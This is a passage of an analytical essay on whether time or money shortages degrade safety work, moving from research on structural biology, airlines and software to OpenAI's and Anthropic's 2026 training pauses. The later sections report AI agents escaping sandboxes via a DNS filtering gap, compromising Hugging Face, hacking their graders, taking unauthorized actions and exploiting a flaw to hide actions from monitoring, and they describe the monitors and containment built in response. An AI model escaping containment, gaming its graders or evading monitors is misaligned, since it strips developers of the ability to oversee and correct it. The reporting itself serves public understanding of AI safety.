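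Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures lead to a published paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. The two kinds of team did work of about the same quality on low-potential proteins, but as potential rose, the quality of the ordinary laboratories' work fell relative to that of the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate sped up high-potential projects by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

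The structural-genomics groups also had larger teams, with about eight authors per structure instead of five. But team size probably wasn't the main reason for their better work, because they did no better on the obscure proteins. They finished more than a year sooner on average, mainly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Total days are therefore a poor measure of how carefully people worked, and an AI developer's testing window could likewise include days that testers spend writing reports or waiting for access.

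Some results are weaker. Teams that turned out to have been in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their work was not significantly lower. Hill and Stein argue that quality depends on whether researchers fear a rival, and many fear one that never appears. When they instead used human proteins, which attract more competition, as an indirect measure of it, the loss of quality reappeared. This method assumes that human proteins are not harder to model for some other reason, and Hill and Stein found no sign that they are. Their timing data also begin when the crystal is ready, so they leave out the earlier stage, which is often the longest.

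In a further experiment, 309 structural biologists each imagined having promising early results. Some read that a rival team was probably working on a very similar project, and others read that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Expecting a rival lowered an index of planned checks by only 3.4%, but it lowered plans to repeat key experiments and run additional ones by 5–10%. In a larger survey of 8,237 scientists, expected competition shortened schedules in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them.

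The respondents thus expected to do almost as many checks in about a third less time. They might have put other projects aside, or they may have been too optimistic, since the actual structures were noticeably worse. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists who received the survey completed it, and people may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

Later teams repaired about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the repairs were expensive. Hill and Stein illustrate why with two examples. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of proteins from the eggs of more than 700 species of bird. If he had rushed and covered only 350, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But if a biologist spends six months on a blurry protein structure instead of a year on a sharp one, the next team has to start almost from the beginning. Together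 they spend 18 months on a result the first team could have reached in 12. At about $120,000 per structure, researchers have spent an estimated $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971.

AI developers face both kinds of repair. A team that skipped some tests before a launch can run them afterward and add the results to the earlier ones, as with the eggs. If the tests reveal that the developer should have filtered something out of the training data, it may have to repeat months of training.

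Hill and Stein also mention AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, in which the company accidentally gave some participants half a dose. They think extreme time pressure was the likely cause. The company could not correct the mistake without enrolling new participants, however much it spent.

### Airlines and workplaces short of money

A shortage of money can also make an organization less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that an operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5% fewer accidents the next year. The relationship was clearest for the smaller airlines in the sample.

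Rose compared profits with later accidents, so the losses that follow a crash can't easily explain the result. But a poorly managed airline may both lose money and neglect safety, in which case more money would not necessarily help. Accidents are also so rare that estimates for a single airline are unreliable. For decades of the study period, the US government regulated fares and routes, which kept competition weaker than it is among AI developers.

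In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used injury records from many US industries and found higher injury rates at companies with more debt. Injury rates also rose when a company unexpectedly lost cash and fell when it unexpectedly gained some. These changes are stronger evidence than a comparison of rich and poor companies, because a windfall doesn't suddenly make managers more competent. Companies with more injuries also lost a substantial part of their market value, so saving money on safety may well have cost their owners more than it saved.

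Neither study measured time pressure. A company short of cash may put off repairs, but it may also speed up its production line or ask for longer shifts, so time pressure could have caused some of the injuries that followed a loss of cash. The two studies therefore can't rule out the view that cost and schedule are a single pressure.

The airline and factory studies are good evidence for the older explanation, that safety declines as money runs short. That explanation may apply to an AI developer whose finances worsen, and OpenAI, with its large losses and commitments, is closer to that position than Anthropic. But testers at Anthropic reported time pressure while its funds were growing rapidly, which no one would have predicted from either study.

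### Budget and schedule pressure in software projects

Software companies are useful for comparing the two shortages because they write down how much time and money a project should need, and managers then allow less. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, used records from 1984 to 1994 at an information technology company with revenue of about $1 billion a year. They measured time pressure as the share of the team's own estimate that managers had removed:

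time pressure = (team's estimate − managers' deadline) / team's estimate

If a team asks for 100 days and gets 60, the pressure is 0.4. The researchers then fitted a curve with a squared term, which allows an outcome to improve up to some level of pressure and get worse beyond it. Projects took the fewest days at a pressure of 0.55, when a team asking for 100 days got 45. They took the least labor at 0.74, when a team asking for 100 days got 26. Within limits, tighter deadlines made teams faster and more productive. The effect on quality was not significant.

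The best levels of pressure seem implausibly high, unless the teams padded their estimates heavily. Nan and colleagues do not report how many projects they studied but acknowledge the sample was small. A small sample can easily miss a real effect, so their result is weak evidence that haste did no harm. The finding about labor also disappeared under one of their two statistical methods.

Another problem with their measure of quality is that time pressure could raise it while lowering the real quality. The measure divides a program's lines of code by the number of defects found in the final rounds of testing, so a higher number is better. Suppose a program of 100,000 lines contains 100 defects. If thorough testing finds 80 of them, the score is 1,250. If testing that a tight deadline cuts short finds only 50, the score rises to 2,000, although the customer receives 50 defects instead of 20.

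Nan and colleagues suggest a different reason for the result, which is that developers under high pressure tend to spend more time and effort maintaining quality rather than meet the deadline. If so, developers could maintain quality because the deadlines were not really firm. A software team can usually deliver a project a few weeks late, though this annoys the client.

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, examined both pressures at a much larger company, with revenue of $25 billion a year. After adjusting for the size, complexity and quality of the software and for how mature the company's methods were, they found that moderate budget cuts made projects faster and reduced the labor they needed, while large cuts did the opposite. They were surprised to find no significant effect of this kind from schedule pressure, and suggest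 that clients who took part in the development may have eroded the benefits of that pressure.

This is the most direct comparison of time and budget shortages, and it doesn't support the idea that time matters more. It also raises a doubt about the 2003 study, which did not include budget pressure. Managers who shorten a schedule often cut the budget too, so some of the effect attributed to time in that study may have come from money.

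The 2009 study measured speed and labor and adjusted for quality, so it can't show whether a shortage of time or of money lets more faults through. Nan and Harter also tested for a curved relationship, and not finding one for schedule pressure doesn't show that schedules had no effect. Still, cost and schedule pressure showed different patterns, which suggests that they are separate pressures.

### Why the results differ

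*The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects* (Basten, 2017) reviewed 13 studies and found mixed results. In some, people under time pressure were more productive or made better decisions. In others, they were less motivated, wrote fewer correct database queries, or reused other people's code unethically. One reason is that researchers mean different things by time pressure. Some ask people whether they feel rushed, others compare two schedules, and most don't explicitly define it.

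The amount of pressure also matters. Basten notes that the link with unethical code reuse appeared only when time pressure was severe. A mild deadline may keep people from wasting time, so a study that mixes mild and severe deadlines can find no average effect. AI developers probably face both. A four-week testing window might improve concentration, while a three-day one leaves tests undone.

Studies also differ in what they measure. In experiments on software testing, people under time pressure found more defects per hour. Suppose a tester finds 20 defects in four hours without a deadline and 14 in two hours with one. Her rate rises from five an hour to seven, but six more defects remain in the software. That may be acceptable for an ordinary program, whose users will report the rest, but it is less so if one of the six could help somebody build a weapon.

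Finally, people respond to the consequences of being late. In the 2003 software study, teams could apparently protect quality by missing the deadline. A scientist who finishes second loses most of the credit, and an FDA office that misses its targets endangers its own funding, so both had stronger reasons than the software teams to finish on time and let quality suffer. That would explain why the clearest harm appears in structural biology, though the evidence there also has by far the largest sample and the most objective measure of quality. Austin's model similarly links shortcuts to the consequences of being late. It predicts fewer shortcuts when deadlines are so tight that most people miss them, but nobody had tested it against data when Basten wrote his review.

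### How closely the cases resemble an AI developer

An AI developer's launch date depends partly on its rivals. Some faults in a model show up within hours of its release, but others, such as a hidden tendency to deceive, could go unnoticed for months. The company can usually withdraw the model but can't undo the damage it has already done.

Structural biology matches the first of these features best, because fear of a rival shortened the work, but it matches the others poorly. The database scores a structure as soon as it arrives, and a poor structure wastes money but rarely hurts anyone directly. Academic teams also work in near secrecy and can't see how far ahead their rivals are, whereas AI developers learn much from each other's releases.

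Apollo 1 seems the closest match to the situation of well-funded AI developers because it involved a rich organization, a rival and irreversible harm. But the Soviet Union didn't set the date of the rehearsal, and NASA had no customers to lose. A single accident also can't show how often hurried work would have ended safely.

FDA reviewers' work is the most similar to AI testers', because both examine a new product before its public release and some dangers appear only once many people use it. Congress, rather than a competitor, set the reviewers' deadline and could have extended it for every drug at once, whereas no authority sets a common deadline for AI developers.

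The software projects are technically similar to parts of AI development, but their clients could usually accept late delivery and their developers could fix most faults afterward. The airlines and factories are useful mainly as a contrast, because they were short of money and any shortage of time resulted from that.

| Case | Money | Time | Outcome | Deadline from a rival? | Did faults show quickly? | Was the harm reversible? |
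|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 | Ample | Short | Three deaths, partly due to haste | Partly | No | No |
| FDA reviews | Increased by fees | Short | More safety problems, but disputed | No | Often not | Partly |
| Structural biology | Similar or slightly larger teams | Short on contested projects | Lower quality | Yes | Yes | Mostly, at a cost |
| Airlines | Short | Not measured | More accidents | No | Often not | No |
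| Workplaces | Short | Not measured | More injuries | No | Varied | Often not |
| Software, 2003 | Not measured | Short to varying degrees | No significant effect on quality | No | Some in testing | Usually |
| Software, 2009 | Short to varying degrees | Short to varying degrees | Budget pressure affected speed and labor; schedule pressure showed no curved effect | No | Not studied | Usually |

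## What the training pauses of 2026 show

In August and September 2026 OpenAI twice halted training of its most advanced models, and in November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next such training run by at least six weeks. These pauses show that competition left both companies some choice about time. They also give some idea of when a rich developer will accept the drawbacks of a delay and what it gets in return.

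Halting training postpones the building of a model, but doesn't necessarily give testers more days with the finished one. A halt can still remove a danger while engineers repair the safeguards, which extra testing days can't do.

### The Hugging Face incident

The events that led to the pauses began in July, when OpenAI was testing models without their usual safeguards in a sandbox, a software environment meant to be isolated. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, the models used a software flaw to escape to the public internet. They then compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later found the agents had built their own message board.

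Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was alarmed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, though he added that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its own tests of hacking ability, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

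OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the incident that it could have responded sooner based on some early signals. More testers would not necessarily have sped up the response, because the signals already existed and the company had not acted on them.

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI attributed its first halt to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

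*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI, immediately after the incident, suspended research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Later it stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of post-training that rewards and penalizes a model's answers) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, along with many other jobs that involved Astra or hacking. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

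Engineers used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and to attack their own defenses to find weaknesses. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol were given tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

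OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not quantify either. It did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. That extra compute takes money rather than time, so a rich company can keep paying for it after training resumes. Part of the two-week pause went to building the monitoring, which OpenAI could then run by spending more.

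The halt cost less than an idle data center would have, because OpenAI moved much of the freed compute to other models. Soon afterward, the company was also short of compute for customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. When chips are that scarce, a developer that stops training can often find another use for them.

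### The 11 days in September

On September 20 an OpenAI agent assigned to look up information inside a sandbox got out again. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training of its newest models, as well as tests and any other runs that gave them tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running normally, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026).

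OpenAI announced the halt on September 25. Hours earlier, it had disclosed a review of several summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the escape.

OpenAI used much of that time, and a great deal of compute, to have AI agents try to break out of its training environment. After the Hugging Face incident, it had closed many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet but kept some for logging, measurement and identity checks. The agents found a weakness in nearly all of the remaining connections. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been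 isolated. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the internet uses. The company patched what it could, told its suppliers about the rest, and now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the model had escaped. Penalizing such behavior in training had not prevented the escape, so the company decided to begin a new run with more preventive measures.

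The September escape provides a rough test of the August halt, which at two weeks was evidently long enough to improve monitoring but too short to find all the gaps in containment. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, much better than in July, when OpenAI missed early signals. But a simple gap in filtering still let the agent out, and the agents that OpenAI then set to work found many more gaps.

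Agents could search for flaws in parallel, so extra compute helped in September, but somebody still had to test each patch. Outside reviewers had not finished that step. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the safety organization Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but in late October the two organizations said they had not verified the repairs.

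### Amodei's argument for slower progress

Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its second halt. He wrote that Anthropic had always spent a good deal on safety, but that he now believed spending was not enough. He thought developers also had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

He said he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. He attributed the faster progress to AI increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If capability grows faster every month, a safety team with a fixed budget falls further behind, and a team with a growing budget may still fall behind if some of its work can't be hurried.

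The weak point of this argument is that AI can also speed up safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and hopes that safeguards will then improve along with the models they restrain. If that happens, developers could do much of the work Amodei wants extra time for by spending more on agents. The September halt gives some support to both sides. Agents found flaws that people had missed, but OpenAI kept training paused while they looked.

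Amodei also addressed an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He thought the objection was right in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight." He thought that if researchers used an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

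His proposal had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed immediately to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did. A year or two of extra time would have to come from the other two parts, which no company can deliver alone.

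### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's August halt by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, after Claude models took unauthorized actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

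Amodei disclosed the longer delay on November 30, in his second essay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it had time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

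The delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sold, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the rest of the company's research and development continued. The most visible sacrifice was in staffing. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety projects from the teams that make models more capable. They already knew Anthropic's models, so they should have become useful faster than new recruits.

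Anthropic did not lack money. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81 billion. Anthropic could have hired 100 more safety staff and started pretraining on time. Instead, it moved existing staff and waited, which suggests that its leaders did not think new money could replace existing staff or extra time.

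Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 46% of a three-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month lead. A company that took three such delays while its closest rival took none could go from three months ahead to more than a month behind.

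This calculation assumes that a model which starts training six weeks late also comes out six weeks late, which may not be true. Researchers can improve the training method while they wait, and more chips may have arrived by January, so a developer could then finish the run faster or get a better model from it. Pretraining might also not have been on the critical path. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. The movement of 100 staff is some evidence that the delay was real, but only someone with access to Anthropic's earlier schedule could know for certain.

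### Whether the time was available all along

A skeptic can take the pauses as proof that safety teams never really lacked time, and that their leaders preferred to use it for something else. OpenAI did not collapse when it paused for two weeks in August, even though its closest rival said it saw no need to pause.

The release dates support this reading. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing the August halt and 56 days after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. That 56-day interval is almost exactly the company's average for the year. The next leading model followed 76 days later, with the September halt in between, but the interval before Sol had been 77 days without any training halt. If the pauses delayed OpenAI's launches, the delay is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Astra might still have been ready in August without the halt, and the release dates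 would not show that delay.

A company's leaders can therefore push the date back by a few weeks and the company will survive, so the strongest version of the time argument, that any wait would ruin a developer, is wrong for delays of that length. They may not be able to do so often or without losing much, and the pauses are little evidence about a delay of six months, which nobody tried.

The companies also gave up less than they would have in a full stop. Their customers kept their products, other research continued, and OpenAI could use its chips elsewhere. Axios wrote that "neither is stopping." The companies used the time they freed mainly for containment, monitoring and security. Those needs are urgent, but this work would not have given more time to testers who complain that they have only three days to examine a finished model.

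### Incidents and leads

A different explanation is that companies find time only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI halted twice, each time after an escape, and in August a written policy also required it to pause. Anthropic saw no need to pause until it found incidents of its own. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling up safely.

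An incident can make a company more willing to pause training in two ways. It makes time more valuable, because the company now knows of a specific fault to repair. It also makes pausing less of a disadvantage, because customers and investors are more likely to accept a pause with an obvious reason, and lawmakers may punish a company that carries on. Either change could make the benefits of pausing outweigh the drawbacks, so a pause alone doesn't show whether leaders had underestimated the danger beforehand or had understood it and felt unable to wait.

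Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against this explanation, because it followed no particular incident. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause alone, yet it waited alone anyway. But the delay came after months of incidents across the industry, so the company may have been reacting to all of them.

A comfortable lead could also have made the delay easier to accept. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had become less worried about Chinese competitors because the two companies had made it harder to train copies of their models on the models' answers. He added that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by a similar amount. OpenAI's two halts totaled 25 days, against Anthropic's 42. If both had slowed by roughly the same amount, Anthropic would have lost little ground to OpenAI. This is an outsider's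 guess, but it fits the view that a lead gives a developer slack.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is skeptical of reading too much virtue into such decisions. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. Only two companies have paused, and only a few times, so nobody can tell these motives apart with much confidence. A better test would be a long delay by a company with a narrow lead, no recent incident and no policy requiring it to stop.

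### Whether the pauses were far too short

The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continues during the delay, so developers can still use most of the six weeks to make progress.

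Amodei expects more from a smaller-sounding promise in the same essay. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Each wait interrupts the process by which one model speeds up work on the next. He proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
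|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland calls some of the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single figure. A one-time delay gains little time if other work can continue during it, while a shorter delay that recurs at a bottleneck gains more, as planners who use the critical-path method would expect.

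If Lifland is right, the delay also hurt Anthropic less than Amodei's description suggests, because losing the same two or three days would matter little in a race to the most powerful AI. But Lifland and Amodei may be measuring different things. The next Claude could come out several weeks late, and Anthropic could lose customers as a result, even if AI as a whole reached dangerous capabilities almost on schedule.

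Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower progress, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align an AI much smarter than people. He thinks the companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

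No delay so far has tested that view, but OpenAI's experience makes it harder to dismiss. The company needed a second halt within weeks of the first, to fix weaknesses in ordinary network security, which engineers understand far better than alignment. It expects to have to "hit pause" again.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who wanted longer pauses, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A predictable pause is more useful to a safety team than a sudden one of the same length, because the team can hire people, reserve chips and design experiments before it begins.

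### An early month or a late one

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. A month of safety work done early can protect every model that follows. A stronger sandbox might have prevented the Hugging Face incident had it been built beforehand, but building it in August could help only with later models. Early research also gives later researchers something to build on. And if AI progress keeps speeding up, a developer that waits until next year to pause for a month will have passed through more dangerous levels of capability by then.

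Amodei's bacteria comparison supports waiting instead. A month spent on weak models may teach researchers little about strong ones, and better AI agents will get more done in a later month. To compare the two effects, suppose a developer faces 12 months of risk and can take one extra month for safety work, during which nothing dangerous runs. Taking the month at the start halves the risk in every later month. If the developer takes it halfway through, researchers have better models to study and cut the remaining risk to a quarter.

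| Extra month for safety work | Chance of a catastrophe if the risk is 2% every month | Chance if the risk is 0.5% a month for six months, then 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| At the start | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Halfway through | 14.0% | 8.6% |

If the risk is steady through the year, the early month is better even though the late one is twice as effective, because the early month also protects the first half of the year; the late month is better if most of the danger comes later. But waiting is risky, because the developer has to recognize the halfway point when it gets there and still be able to stop. By then it may have a closer rival, larger bills and a model that its staff already depend on.

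There is a good case for working on containment and weight security early, because both are useful whatever later models turn out to be like, and the theft of a model can't be undone. Research that needs examples of advanced misbehavior has to wait until models can produce them, preferably inside a secure sandbox.

### Giving up ground to China

In late September, the same week that OpenAI announced its second halt, President Trump rejected slowing down. He told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes." He said that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot, and that he intended to keep it that way.

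A lead of 6 to 12 months can absorb a few short delays but not many. Four six-week delays would take up 24 weeks, nearly all of a six-month lead, if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Lifland and the opponents of a slowdown agree on this. Lifland concludes that the United States has to negotiate with China, because safety work needs years and the American lead is much shorter, whereas Trump drew the opposite conclusion.

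In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz accepts this part, though he disagrees with much of the essay.

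The objection is also weaker against some uses of time than others. Anthropic spent part of its six weeks on protecting model weights. If a Chinese competitor stole a finished model, it would catch up in a day, so a delay that prevented the theft would preserve more of the American lead than it used up. Alignment work does not protect the lead in this way, so the trade-off remains for that work.

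China might also slow down somewhat. At a meeting the same week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. Amodei welcomed White House steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could warn each country about the other's accidents, but neither side has promised to train its models more slowly.

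### Waiting together and the White House accord

A developer loses less from each day of delay if its rivals also wait, because it keeps more of its lead. Suppose a company is 30 days ahead and delays its next model by 42 days. If its rival carries on, the company ends up 12 days behind. If the rival loses 25 days, as OpenAI did in its two halts, the company is still 13 days ahead. If the rival also waits 42 days, the lead remains 30 days, and the company loses only what it would have earned by selling the model sooner. Gan's hurdle is much higher for a developer that waits alone for the same reason.

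Leaders at both companies seem to accept this. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that would include rival labs, although Siddiqui notes that agreement may be hard to reach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

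Each company would need to know that the others had stopped. A developer could announce a pause and secretly continue with a different training run, and even an honest developer has to decide what counts as a pause. OpenAI's August halt covered one kind of training on certain models, while Anthropic's delay covered another kind on a model that did not yet exist. Under a common rule that required only a six-week pause, each company could choose to stop the training it needed least.

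The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses part of this problem. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own commitment to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can check its safety practices. Advocating these steps does not make them mandatory, and evaluators alone do not slow developers down. Two months after the accord, Amodei was still asking for laws that would require such evaluators and block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

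As he describes it, the accord gives a developer no assurance that its rivals will wait when it does. Embedded evaluators could confirm whether a rival that had promised to stop a training run had actually stopped it. Government supervisors already work alongside bank staff in a similar arrangement, but they have legal authority.
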